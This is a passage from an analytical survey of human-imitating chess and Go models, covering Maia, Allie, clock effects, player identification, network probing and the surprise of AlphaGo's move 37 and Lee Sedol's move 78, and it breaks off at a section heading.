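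The models differed much more in strength than in accuracy. According to Marcus, Maia-3 plays too well when set to a low rating, and Allie 2.0 drifts away from the right strength at both ends of the scale. Models can tie in accuracy and still differ in strength, because a few percentage points of probability on bad moves can decide games while hardly changing how often the model's first choice matches the human's move. The prediction results are easy to trust because they put a rival slightly ahead of Marcus's own model. The strength grades favour Chessbook-1, so they should be repeated by someone with no model in the comparison.

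### Search that depends on the position

The original Allie also had trouble matching strong players when it sampled its moves, but Zhang and colleagues found that a small amount of search largely fixed this. They tested several versions of Allie, along with the Maia networks, in 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess.

The error is the gap between the program's performance rating and the average rating of its human opponents, calculated separately for each 200-point band of opponents. The performance rating is estimated from the program's results in that band under the International Chess Federation's rules, by which a player who scores 75% performs 193 points above the average opponent.

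| How the program chose its moves | Average error | Largest error | Performance against players rated 1100 | Performance against players rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest Maia network | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampling | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie set to 2500, most likely move | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, same amount of search for every move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
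| Allie, search adjusted to the position | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

Sampling worked well against weak players but scored only 11.1% against those rated above 2400. When set to 2500 and always playing its most likely move, Allie still lost three quarters of its games at that level.

The adjusted version sets the number of search passes in proportion to how long Allie predicts a person will think about the move, with 50 for an average position. A position that would make a person think three times as long as usual gets about 150 passes, while an obvious recapture might get only a handful. The search uses Allie's own policy and value, both learned from human games, without a stronger engine.

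The search also has to avoid turning Allie into an ordinary engine. Zhang and colleagues describe its outcome, given enough passes, as the set of probabilities π that maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ D(π, p)

where Q(a) is the average result the search expects from move a, p is the human policy, and D measures how far π has moved from p. The solution makes π(a) proportional to p(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ), so a move needs both some human probability and a decent expected result. In an ordinary tree search, λ shrinks as the passes increase, and long searches drift away from human play. Zhang and colleagues rescaled the search to hold λ steady.

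Search removes the odd blunder this way. Suppose, for illustration, that a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the right move has a Q of 0.5, the blunder has a Q of −0.5, and λ is 0.25. The blunder's weight shrinks by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and its probability drops from 5% to about 0.1%. A program that blundered twice a game would then blunder about once in 26 games.

The two kinds of search match human moves equally often, so accuracy alone would not have distinguished them. Against players rated about 1100, Allie was still almost 100 points too strong with the adjustment, and plain sampling came closer to their strength. The games were casual and did not affect Lichess ratings, so some opponents may not have been trying their hardest.

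### Whether players can tell

Allie also imitates how long people think and when they resign. Its predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.70 with real ones. It resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human player resigned and in 0.1% of those where the player carried on.

After each game, Zhang and colleagues asked players whether their opponent had played like a human. For Allie, 28.9% strongly agreed, compared with 24.8% for Maia. Players were also more likely to strongly agree that they had enjoyed the game (38.6% for Allie and 27.5% for Maia). This is weak evidence that Allie could pass for a person, because everyone knew they were playing a program. The invitation to take part was titled *Play against @AllieTheChessBot, yet another human-like chess bot*.

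One player, rated 1998, commented that it was strange for Allie to take several seconds to capture a rook at the end of a combination, because a person would have planned the capture and played it at once. Another, rated 2004, thought it unlike a human to keep trading pieces while a piece behind, but doubted that it would have seemed suspicious in a normal game.

Many players complained that Allie blundered late in the game, even though its predictions are most accurate there. Zhang and colleagues suspect that knowing the opponent was a bot influenced these opinions. The complaints and the accuracy result could also both be correct, since late positions often have one obvious move, which raises accuracy, and a single mistake there can lose the game.

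Zhang and colleagues call for a proper Turing test, in which players do not know whether they face a person or a program of similar strength. The Maia team planned such tests when it introduced its first networks. Its website, relaunched in Maia Chess' *platform v1* (2025), runs a public "bot-or-not" test.

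## Reading human decision patterns out of the model

A person usually meets a given middlegame position once, at one rating and with one amount of time left on the clock. A researcher can run that position through a trained model repeatedly, changing one input each time, and record how the predicted move changes. Researchers have done this with the player's rating, clock time and identity. The results describe the model, and they describe people only to the extent that the model has captured how people choose.

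### How choices change with rating

Judging by the predictions of the original Maia networks, a weak club player's typical move is closer to a much stronger amateur's than to an engine's. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared the networks, the one for players rated 1100 predicted the same move as the 1300 network in 79% of positions and as the 1900 network in 65%. No Maia network agreed that often with any version of Stockfish or Leela.

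The differences between ratings are easiest to study in what Tang and colleagues call transitional positions, where the model predicts an inferior move at every rating up to some point and the best move at every rating above it. About 22% of positions are transitional for Maia-2, compared with about 17% for the separate Maia networks. The rating at which the prediction switches estimates when most players start to find the move, and a coach could use it to choose exercises.

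Maia-2's coherence makes that estimate more believable, since a switch within one network is less likely to be an accident of training than a difference between two networks. Tang and colleagues designed the network to encourage smooth change without enforcing it, so some of the smoothness may still come from the design. The switch also reflects a comparison between different people. A player who climbs from 1500 to 1700 may not adopt the average habits of players at each rating along the way, since many of those players never improve.

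### Which mistakes are predictable

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that better human moves were easier to predict, and that accuracy rose with the gap between the best move and the second best. When a position has only one good move, that move is often obvious, such as a recapture, while there are usually many ways to go wrong. The Maia networks still predicted blunders better than Leela did at almost every level of severity. Maia-2 improved on Maia most clearly for errors and blunders.

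McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a separate network to predict whether the next move would be a blunder, a move that lowers the player's winning chances by at least 10 percentage points. Half of the test positions led to blunders, so guessing would score 50%. The network scored 67.7% from the board alone and 71.7% when it also received the players' ratings, the time remaining and the engine's evaluation. The move-prediction networks did much worse at this task.

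Blunders were easier to predict for groups of players than for individuals. For positions that had occurred more than ten times, a network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than a tenth of the players who reached the position blundered. Whether one person blunders is partly luck, and grouping the decisions averages out some of that luck. Positions that recur this often come almost entirely from the opening or the late stages of a game, so the result does not extend to the middlegame.

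### Recognition and calculation

Psychologists have long asked how much of expert play is recognition of familiar patterns and how much is calculation. In *Matilda*, Jason Carlson summarises the classic work of Adriaan de Groot, who found that masters calculate little more than weaker players, and of William Chase and Herbert Simon, who attributed the masters' advantage to perception. A human-move model without search resembles pure recognition, because it goes from position to move probabilities in one step. Adding an engine's evaluations as an input tests whether calculation explains anything more.

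Carlson trained two copies of his system on the same games, one with Stockfish's evaluations and one without. The evaluations reduced the cross-entropy loss by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1% for those rated 2900 to 3000 and 9.6% for those above 3000. The copy without evaluations improved on Maia-3 by only about half a percent, so additional games by strong players do not explain the gain.

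Carlson mostly left out engine evaluations for blitz games below 2800, so the chess results can't show whether calculation matters less for weaker players, but his Go experiment can. In Go, search evaluations made almost no difference for strong amateurs but reduced the loss by 1.8% for professional games from 2014–15 and by 2.2% for those from 2025. The two reductions are statistically indistinguishable, so they are unlikely to come from professionals memorising engine moves.

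This is fair evidence that the best players' choices match the results of calculation in a way that weaker players' choices do not. It is weaker evidence that the best players calculated at the board, because a player with enough experience might reject a tempting mistake on sight, and the game record would look the same.

### What the clock changes

Neither Maia-3 nor Allie receives the time a player has left as input. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Victor Dziwniel and Tianxiang Lu measured how much worse a model does without clock information. They trained two networks with Maia-3's architecture and about 23 million parameters each. One receives the time limit, both players' remaining time and the thinking times for the last eight half-moves, encoded as four tokens added to the 64 that represent the squares. The other receives zeros instead.

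Both networks trained for a million steps on the same 1.8 billion Lichess positions. Dziwniel and Lu balanced the data across ratings from 1200 to 2500 and across rapid, blitz and bullet games (in bullet, each player has only a minute or two). They tested the networks on about 1.49 million positions from games played in May 2026.

| Share of starting time left | Accuracy with clock | Accuracy without clock | Gain in points |
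|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 54.76% | 54.18% | 0.58 |
| 20–50% | 59.41% | 58.60% | 0.81 |
| 5–20% | 59.60% | 58.45% | 1.15 |
| Less than 5% | 59.05% | 56.61% | 2.45 |
| All positions | 56.19% | 55.46% | 0.73 |

The clock adds little when players have plenty of time, but about four times as much in the last 5%. To check that this was not due to chance in one training run, Dziwniel and Lu trained three more pairs of networks, one with the clock and one without, for a quarter as many steps. The network with the clock did better in every comparison, by an average of 0.61 points overall and 2.36 in the last 5%.

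The gain also grows with rating, from 0.61 points for players rated 1200–1500 to 0.91 for those rated 2100–2500. Dziwniel and Lu suggest that strong players manage their time deliberately and practise playing fast, which would make their reactions to the clock more regular and so easier for a model to learn.

Running out of time makes people play much worse. In a balanced sample of 329,000 positions, their average loss was 60 centipawns when they had more than half their time left and 136 in the last 5%. In that last 5%, moves sampled from the network given the clock as an input came within 1.4 centipawns of the human average. The network without the clock input was 14.9 centipawns too strong there and too weak when players had plenty of time, because it has only one policy for both situations.

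These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the clock, since players tend to be short of time late in a game, when the positions are different too. Dziwniel and Lu therefore took 183,426 positions in which the player was in time trouble and ran each through the network twice, once with the real clock inputs and once with inputs describing a game without time pressure. They sampled moves and used Stockfish to count the blunders. The table gives the results for positions with less than 5% of the time left. Positions with 5–20% left showed the same pattern.

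| Who chose the move | Blunder rate |
|---|---|
| The human players | 11.6% |
| Network with the real clock | 11.4% |
| Network without clock inputs | 9.5% |
| Network with a comfortable clock | 9.0% |

On a separate sample, the network's blunder rate rose gradually from 5.2% with a full clock to 8.8% with 2% of the starting time left. The larger network beats Maia-3 by 4.9 points in severe time trouble, but 4.3 points of that lead disappeared when Dziwniel and Lu replaced its clock inputs with those from a random position with the same time limit.

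The fixed-board test is a controlled experiment on the network. The board, the ratings and the weights are the same in both runs, so the clock inputs must cause the rise from 9.0% to 11.4%.

The 9.0% is the network's estimate, learned from other players in other positions, and not the result of a controlled experiment on people. Nobody knows how often the same players would have blundered in the same positions with time to spare. Players who find a game confusing think for longer, so a low clock is partly a sign of confusion. The network's estimate of the clock's effect could therefore include some blunders that confusion caused, and this is more likely because its inputs include recent thinking times. Measuring the effect on people would require giving randomly chosen players more or less time for the same positions.

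In one chart heading, Dziwniel and Lu write that "blunders are clock-caused", but they explain in their limitations section that the results describe fitted models "rather than human behavior itself". The second description is the accurate one. The results on blunders and centipawn loss also come from a single training run per network.

The study also found that how long people think is related to the move they play. Its thinking-time predictions were off by 2.33 seconds on average when the network was given the person's move, and by 3.75 seconds when Dziwniel and Lu removed that information. When a position allows both a forced recapture and a risky sacrifice, people who choose the sacrifice tend to have thought for longer.

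### Recognising individual players

Players with the same rating and time left still play differently. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a paper on chess language models that imitate particular players, uses the term "behavioral fingerprints" for a player's consistent tendencies in similar positions, beyond the strength of their moves.

Players' decision patterns are distinctive enough to identify them. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adapted a method for recognising speakers by their voices. Its network converts each game into a list of 512 numbers, using only one player's moves and the boards before and after them. Training pulls together the lists from games by the same player and pushes apart those from different players. To identify an unknown player, the researchers average the lists from 100 of that player's games and find the closest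 average among known players. The method picked the right person from thousands of candidates 98% of the time. It also worked on grandmasters, although the network had trained on amateur games.

Some of this may be memory rather than style. Many players repeat the same few openings, and informed observers already use openings to guess who is behind a strong anonymous account. The researchers therefore compared their method with one that uses only five opening moves per game, and designed the test so that they could leave out the early moves. They also raise a privacy concern, because a similar method might identify people from other records of their behaviour.

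Predicting an individual's next move is harder than recognising the individual. As the previous section mentioned, continuing Maia's training on one person's games helped only with about 5,000 games. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, estimate that playing that many takes about 1,000 hours, and that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have done so. Their system, Maia4All, needs 20 games. It builds on Maia-2 and its vectors for the rating bands, in two stages:

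1. The researchers choose a set of prototype players who have long records and a balanced range of ratings. Each prototype gets a vector of their own, and further training adjusts the vectors and the rest of the network together. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) puts the requirement at around 2,500 games per prototype.
2. For a new player, a second network finds the most similar prototype. The new player's vector starts as a copy of the prototype's, and training on the 20 games adjusts it.

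Maia4All raised accuracy from 51.4% to 53.2%. Training Maia-2 directly on 20 games barely improved accuracy, and the original Maia became worse after training on 1,000 games. Maia4All's gain is large for so little data, but it is under two points. Most of what a model can predict about a person's next move can already be predicted from the position and the player's rating.

Carlson reached a similar conclusion with *Matilda*, which can also take a vector of 32 numbers for each player. The vectors reduced the loss by only 0.41% for players rated 2500 and above. For club players, the reduction grew as ratings fell, from 0.28% just below 2500 to 1.39% between 1000 and 1250, which Carlson attributes to the wider range of reasonable moves at that level. A new player's vector became useful after about 60 moves, or roughly two games. The vectors mostly capture something other than strength, since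 they account for only 12% to 16% of the variation in players' ratings.

An effect this small can still identify a player because it adds up over many moves. Suppose a player's own vector lowers the loss by 0.005 per move, about 0.4% of a typical loss of 1.3. Over 100 games of 35 moves, the total reduction is 3,500 × 0.005 = 17.5. The record is then e^17.5, or about 40 million, times as probable under that player's vector as under a generic one.

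Models of individual players can also simulate games between them. *Amadeus* (2026) fits one model to each of two players, leaving out any games they played against each other, and then has the models play. Each model receives the opponent's rating, so it can adapt to the opponent's strength, but it has no examples of how its player behaves against that person.

### What researchers find inside the network

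Monroe and colleagues looked for chess concepts inside Maia-3 with a transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce Maia-3's internal computations using only a few of its 8,192 features at a time. They interpreted features by collecting the positions that activate them most strongly and, since each of Maia-3's tokens stands for a square, checking which squares cause the activation.

Many features correspond to forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, or to pins, and they are most active on the squares involved. The researchers could make sense of others only after locating them on the board. Monroe and colleagues describe 20 features from each layer, in effect a random sample, and call the findings preliminary. Finding a fork feature shows that the network represents forks, but not that the feature affects the predicted move or that people notice the same forks.

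A probe is a small classifier that predicts a fact about the position or the players from the numbers a network computes internally. If it succeeds, the network contains that fact in an easily readable form. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes a network trained only to continue the text of recorded games. A probe on this network distinguished White players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 much better than a probe on an untrained network did. The network had apparently learned to estimate a player's strength from the moves because this helps it predict the next one.

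### Low-rated predictions with high-rated information

When Maia-2 predicts a blunder at a low rating, it might lack the information needed for a better move, or it might have that information and use it differently. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested these two explanations on more than a million positions where Maia-2 predicts a blunder at its lowest rating setting but the best move at some higher setting and every setting above it. They defined 172 concepts that a program can check from the board, such as whether a particular piece is under threat, and trained probes to detect each one.

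The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point across the 11 rating settings. Probes trained at one setting also worked at the others. So Maia-2 represents threats about as reliably at its lowest setting as at its highest, but at the lowest it predicts moves that don't address them.

Jiao and colleagues then tried to recover the good moves. In one experiment, they retrained only the final layer, making a separate version for each of 71 concepts. This layer turns internal numbers into move scores and contains 8.2% of the parameters. In another experiment, they left the weights alone and amplified internal features associated with the relevant concept. The table shows how often the model then chose the best move when set to a rating below 1200.

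| Change to Maia-2 | Best move chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 14.4% |
| Amplify randomly chosen features | 16.3% |
| Amplify features for the relevant concept | 42.7% |
| Retrain final layer, using the highest rating setting only | 80.0% |
| Retrain final layer, using all rating settings | 82.8% |

The fourth row matters most, because that layer had never trained on the network's low-rating states and still found good moves in them. On positions that involved other concepts, the retrained layers did worse than the original at every rating band except the lowest, so retraining did not simply produce a stronger player.

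A beginner who leaves a knight undefended may not have noticed the threat. Maia-2 can predict that mistake while representing the threat accurately, so a correct prediction does not show what the beginner was thinking. Jiao and colleagues make the same point about simulated students in education, where reproducing typical beginner's errors does not show that a simulation matches what a student knows.

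The finding covers only facts about the current board, represented by 172 concepts, and Jiao and colleagues have not yet tested plans that take several moves. Tang and colleagues had earlier found that Maia-2's internal agreement with Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position rises with the rating setting, while its information about whether a player can capture the enemy queen does not. The low settings may therefore lack some longer-term judgement even though they represent immediate threats. The experiments also show that good moves can be recovered from the low-rating states, but not how the rating input produces bad ones.

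### Building the reasons in

Researchers can also test how well the reasons people give for their moves predict play. In *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess*, Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues (2025) turned advice from chess textbooks into short programs that follow a game. Five count how often each type of piece has moved, eight track basic strategies such as controlling the centre and castling early, and three track more advanced ideas such as pins and exchanges. A simple classifier takes the programs' states before and after each possible move and predicts whether the player made that move.

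The classifiers were trained on only the opening moves of 5,000 rapid games between players rated 1200 to 1600. They were right about 80% to 84% of the time, compared with the 47% to 53% the paper reports for Maia. Skidanov and colleagues describe this as a lead of 27 to 36 percentage points, although the paper's full title gives the improvement as 25%.

The comparison is misleading. The classifiers answer a yes-or-no question about one move at a time, on data the researchers balanced between played and unplayed moves, so guessing would score about 50%. Maia's scores are close to its accuracy at picking one move out of all the legal ones. In a position with 30 legal moves, a classifier with 80% accuracy would wrongly mark about six of the 29 unplayed moves as played, and would still have to choose among the marked moves. When Skidanov and colleagues tried the harder task of estimating how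 likely each move is, they could not match Maia.

One advantage of the approach is that its inputs are ideas a player would recognise, so a simple model's weights show how strongly central control or king safety is associated with the moves people choose. But the weights would look the same whether a player castled from habit or out of concern for the king.

### Whose decisions the model describes

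Nearly all these findings come from Lichess. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg collected their data, the average rating there was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. Dziwniel and Lu drew their test positions from players rated 1200 to 2500, and the study that identified players from their games mainly used people who had played at least 1,000 games. The data include few or no complete beginners, occasional players or professionals in slow tournament games. Dziwniel and Lu warn that people may behave differently on other sites or at a physical board.

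A model's policy may not match any one person, even within the population it describes. In the invented position from the earlier sections, 64% of players recapture and 27% castle. Every player might recapture about two times in three, or 64% of them might always recapture while 27% always castle. Most positions occur only once, so the records rarely show which is true, and the model gives the same probabilities in both cases.

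If half the players at some rating attack whenever they can and the other half always defend, a model that samples each move from the average of the two groups would keep switching between attack and defence over a whole game, which none of those players would do. Giving the model the previous moves helps a little, because they contain clues about which kind of player is moving, and a vector fitted to one person's games helps more.

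## Measuring how unlikely a move is for a person

The usual way to turn a human-move model's probability for a move into a measure of surprise is to take its negative logarithm:

surprise(move) = −log₂ p(move)

Here p(move) is the probability the model gave the move before anyone played it, and surprise is measured in bits. A move with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, a move with a probability of one quarter has 2 bits, and each further halving of the probability adds 1 bit. The number of bits is roughly how many times in a row a fair coin would have to land heads to be equally improbable.

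Apart from the unit, this is the cross-entropy loss for a single move. That loss uses the natural logarithm, so it comes out 0.693 times as large. Training a human-move model therefore means lowering its average surprise at what people do. The smallest Maia-3's average loss of 1.387 is 2.0 bits per move. In the invented chess position from the earlier sections, the scores are as follows:

| White's move | Probability | Surprise | Centipawn loss |
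|---|---|---|---|
| Recapture the pawn | 64% | 0.6 bits | 110 |
| Castle | 27% | 1.9 bits | 160 |
| Quiet rook move | 2% | 5.6 bits | 0 |
| Each of seven other moves | 1% | 6.6 bits | 300 |

The best move in the position is less surprising than seven bad moves. If players rated 2500 choose the rook move 20% of the time, its surprise for them is only 2.3 bits.

### Move 37

The most famous use of such a probability concerns move 37 of the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, played in Seoul on 10 March 2016. AlphaGo played black, and Aja Huang, a DeepMind programmer, placed its stones on the board. Lee had left the board to smoke when Huang placed the stone for move 37.

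The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, explains in *David Silver*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, that players learn from a young age to make this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board. AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Pressing down from there lets the opponent extend along the fourth line and enclose the three lines beneath it, which players had thought gave away too much territory.

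Many people first thought someone had made a mistake. According to Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, a match commentator checked his screens for an error before deciding he was seeing "an original move". In the 2017 documentary *AlphaGo*, another commentator calls the move very surprising and says he thought it was a mistake, and a third can't tell whether it is good or bad, according to an automatic transcript of the film in Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*.

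Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo in October 2015 and then become an adviser to DeepMind. He too assumed at first that the program had gone wrong. In the film he describes a "big shock", because people would never play the move and think it is bad. As he kept looking, he came to feel that it made all of Black's earlier stones work together like a network, and his best-known comment from that day is "So beautiful."

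Lee came back and thought for more than 12 minutes instead of the usual minute or two. He later said he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities. DeepMind's page on AlphaGo quotes him as saying "when I saw this move, I changed my mind" and "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." He resigned the game, and at the press conference he said he was speechless and had never felt that he was leading.

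These reactions are good evidence that the move surprised strong players but weaker evidence that it won the game, although Hassabis calls it the critical move. According to a report in the American Go E-Journal, professional commentators could not tell who was ahead around the middle of the game, while Hassabis said AlphaGo's own estimates had favoured it from the midway point. Google's day-by-day account of the match, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), quotes the Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk, who blamed the loss on mistakes Lee made after running short of time.

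AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later engine, would have played one other move first, waited for the reply, and then chosen the same shoulder hit as AlphaGo.

### Where "one in ten thousand" came from

In a post just after the match, Google, DeepMind's parent company, put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, citing only "our data". In the documentary, a DeepMind researcher recalls that professional commentators almost all agreed that no human would have chosen the move, and that this prompted a "poke around in AlphaGo", which turned up the probability. Fan Hui attributes the figure to "AlphaGo's calculations". DeepMind's page on AlphaGo gives it as a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being used", without mentioning that it refers to human players.

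None of these accounts names the network, but judging by AlphaGo's design, the only strong candidate is the main policy network, which learned from human games and supplies the priors for the search. Another version was trained further through self-play to win, so it no longer estimates what people do. Silver and colleagues also trained a much cruder model on human games, which AlphaGo uses to play games out quickly to the end, but it predicts only 24.2% of expert moves correctly.

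The figure is therefore almost certainly the main network's prior for move 37, which the program would have computed anyway during its search. A DeepMind team member who visited the English commentary during game 2 also described that network as trained to imitate the players of high-level games. This is still an inference, since DeepMind has not confirmed it in any of these accounts.

The network that produced the figure was probably slightly different from the published one. Silver and colleagues report 57.0% accuracy for an earlier version, and DeepMind improved the policy network before the Seoul match. The network learned to imitate mostly strong amateurs, whose games the team had downloaded from the internet. The figure estimates how often players like those would choose the move, and it does not directly describe professionals with two hours each to think.

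In bits, 1/10,000 is log₂ 10,000 = 13.3, a little less likely than 13 heads in a row.

### Lee's move 78

Lee had lost three games before the fourth, on 13 March, in which he played white. AlphaGo had built a large area in the centre. At move 78, after spending several minutes of his dwindling time, Lee played a wedge, a stone placed between two of the opponent's. Michael Redmond, an American professional of the highest rank, called the move "really brilliant", and the Chinese professional Gu Li compared it to the play of a god. AlphaGo responded with a mistake, its estimate of its winning chances fell sharply over the following moves, and it resigned after move 180.

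Google's post gives move 78 the same 1 in 10,000 as move 37. Coconote's transcript of the documentary has a more exact figure of 0.007% (about 1 in 14,000, or 13.8 bits), which someone reads out when the team looks up the move after the game. The transcript contains many errors, so the number may be wrong, but it agrees with a post in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, whose writer recalls an interview in which Hassabis put the chance at less than 1 in 10,000. The probabilities of the two moves probably differ slightly, even though Google's post gives the same round figure for both.

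The low probability may help to explain AlphaGo's collapse, because its search spends little effort on replies with low priors, but it has no bearing on whether the move was sound. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reports that Redmond reviewed the game again and by the next day was convinced that move 78 did not work. On that view, the move won the game because AlphaGo answered it badly.

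### Rare moves are common

The chance of seeing some move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is much higher than 1 in 10,000, because a Go position contains many unlikely moves. Suppose a position has 250 legal moves, which Silver and colleagues give as typical for Go, and the model assigns a probability of 1/10,000 to each of 200 of them. Their combined probability is 200 × 0.0001 = 2%, so a person who chooses as the model predicts will play one of them about once in 50 such positions.

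According to Google's match reports, the last three games lasted 176, 180 and 280 moves, or 318 turns for each side. If every position had been like the imagined one, an ordinary human player would have played about six 13.3-bit moves in those games. Real positions vary, and the unlikely moves have a much lower combined probability when one reply is forced, but a single 13.3-bit move in a match is still unremarkable.

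To find out how rare an event is, we need the total probability of all the moves at least as unlikely as the one played:

T(move) = Σ p(a), summed over every move a with p(a) ≤ p(move)

In the imagined Go position, T is 2% for each of the 200 rare moves, or 5.6 bits instead of 13.3. In the invented chess position, the rook move has a probability of 2%, but T is 9% because it includes the seven moves at 1%. Calculating T for move 37 would require the probabilities of all the other moves available to AlphaGo, but the accounts of the match give only the probability of move 37 itself. When Silver and colleagues illustrated the network's output with a position from an informal game against Fan Hui, they printed only probabilities above 0.1%, which is ten times the probability of move 37.

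Random blunders score just as highly. A program that picked among the 250 moves with equal probability would choose one of the 200 rare ones, each with a surprise of 13.3 bits, 80% of the time. Hassabis says in the Google Arts & Culture exhibition that anyone can be original by playing at random, and that a creative move must also be effective.

In game 4, after Lee's wedge, AlphaGo played a series of moves that baffled those watching. One commentator said they were "not human moves" and that some were clear mistakes. The film doesn't give their probabilities, but they may well have been as low as that of move 37.

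### Errors in very small probabilities

A human-move model is least reliable for rare moves, which matter most here, because it learns how likely a type of move is mainly from the occasions when people play it. Suppose a model gives fifth-line shoulder hits a probability of 1/10,000 in each of 30,000 positions where one is possible. If the model is right, people should have played the move about three times. But finding it once or six times in the records would not be very unusual, and the rates estimated from those two counts would differ by a factor of six.

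Researchers can partly get round this by pooling predictions. If a million test positions each have 200 moves that the model gives a probability of 1/10,000, people should have played about 20,000 of those 200 million moves. That is enough to check whether the model is right on average, but it could still be wrong about particular kinds of move. If half of the pooled moves really have a probability of 1/5,000 and people never play the other half, the average is still 1/10,000, and we cannot tell from the check which half a fifth-line shoulder hit belongs to.

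The records also include misclicks by people playing online and nonsense moves by players who have lost interest in a game. A network trained on such games learns to give a little probability to moves that nobody would choose on purpose. Its estimate for a strange move therefore combines the chance that a player would choose it deliberately with the chance that a player would make it by mistake. Some observers first thought move 37 had been played by mistake.

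These errors matter less on a logarithmic scale. If the true probability of move 37 was ten times DeepMind's figure, the surprise falls only from 13.3 bits to 10.0. Under any plausible correction, the move was very unlikely for the players in the training data. Small differences in surprise are not reliable, so the half-bit difference between move 37 and move 78 doesn't show that Lee's move was more surprising.

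### Whose games set the baseline

The model's probability of 1/10,000 for move 78 could mean that only one player in ten thousand would have found the move, or that every player would make such a move once in 10,000 similar positions. In the documentary, someone on the DeepMind side assumes the first reading. There is a little evidence for it in the film, where a member of the team adds that Lee had described the wedge as the only move. If so, the move was hardly surprising for Lee Sedol in that position, though it had a surprisal of 13.8 bits under a model of strong amateurs.

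The same reasoning applies to engines. KataGo would have played the shoulder hit after one preliminary exchange, so a model trained to predict KataGo's moves would give it a far higher probability than AlphaGo's human-trained network did.

A move's surprise also depends on when the games used to measure it were played. AlphaGo's network learned from games that people had played before they saw AlphaGo. In the interview, Silver says that players now consider the fifth-line shoulder hit reasonable and that it has become part of Go knowledge. If one strong player in a hundred would choose it today, its surprise has dropped to 6.6 bits. Seeing the move work would be enough to cause this drop, even if no one had got better at judging the original position.

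### How professional Go changed after AlphaGo

Professionals began copying AlphaGo within about a year. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes one example in detail, the early 3-3 invasion. A player who puts a stone on the 3-3 point, where the two third lines cross near a corner, can take the corner from an opponent who has claimed it. The textbook sequence secures the corner but gives the opponent a strong wall facing the centre, and players had long considered this a bad result in the opening. AlphaGo left out the last few exchanges, which made its corner slightly less secure but also left the opponent with a weaker wall.

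By April 2017 at least one professional had tried the new version in an official game. Baker and Fan also describe how AlphaGo departed from the usual line in the Magic Sword, a complicated family of corner sequences. The new line gives the opponent a powerful wall that is less valuable than it looks. Kim Jiseok, a leading Korean professional, played the new line in a tournament and won.

In October 2017, Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* reported that professionals were trying the 3-3 invasion in tournaments but were not clearly winning with it consistently, perhaps because they did not yet understand how to follow it up. A human-move model trained only on games from before 2016 would have given these moves high surprise scores, although the players were copying an engine.

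Baker and Fan Hui quote world champion Zhou Ruiyang as saying that players felt freer after AlphaGo and that everyone was trying to play in a style nobody had tried before. DeepMind selected this testimony, and Fan had worked for the project. A broader test needs game records from many players over many years.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, published in PNAS. They collected more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each decision, they used a superhuman Go program to compare the chances of winning after the person's move with the chances after the program's own choice, which required 58 billion simulated game patterns. A smaller gap meant a better decision. They also recorded whether each move was novel, meaning that it had not appeared before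 in the records.

Shin and colleagues found that professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. Novel moves became more frequent and more strongly associated with good decisions. They suggest that the programs may have prompted players to leave traditional strategies and explore, which improved their play.

The timing fits that explanation, but the study compares time periods and has no control group of professionals without access to AI. Some of the improvement probably came from memorising what engines play. Because an engine also graded the moves, a player who reproduced an engine's opening would score well even without understanding it.

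In *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) studied 749,190 professional Go moves from around the time when a strong AI program became publicly available. Move quality improved most in the early part of the game, and players' moves agreed with the program's suggestions more often than before. Younger players improved more than older ones. This pattern fits both explanations, because the opening is where engine advice is easiest to memorise, but also where positions are most uncertain and players have the most to learn.

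More novelty does not necessarily mean more variety. Suppose professionals used to play two replies, A and B, equally often in a common corner position. An engine then plays C, which nobody had tried, and within a few years 90% of professionals play C and 10% play A. The first games with C count as novel. But the average surprise of a professional's choice, measured by a model whose probabilities match these percentages, has fallen from 1 bit to 0.47 because their choices have become more alike.

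In this example, C would have a surprise of only 0.15 bits for a model trained on the new games, but would still be among the least likely moves on the board for one trained on the old games.

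## Scoring a move for brilliance or creativity

A blunder can be as improbable as a brilliant move, so researchers who score moves for brilliance combine surprise with a measure of how good the move is. Three research groups have tried this in chess. They differ mainly in what they use to represent a person's expectations: a weak engine, a shallow search or the moves people played in earlier games.

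### Predicting which moves people call brilliant

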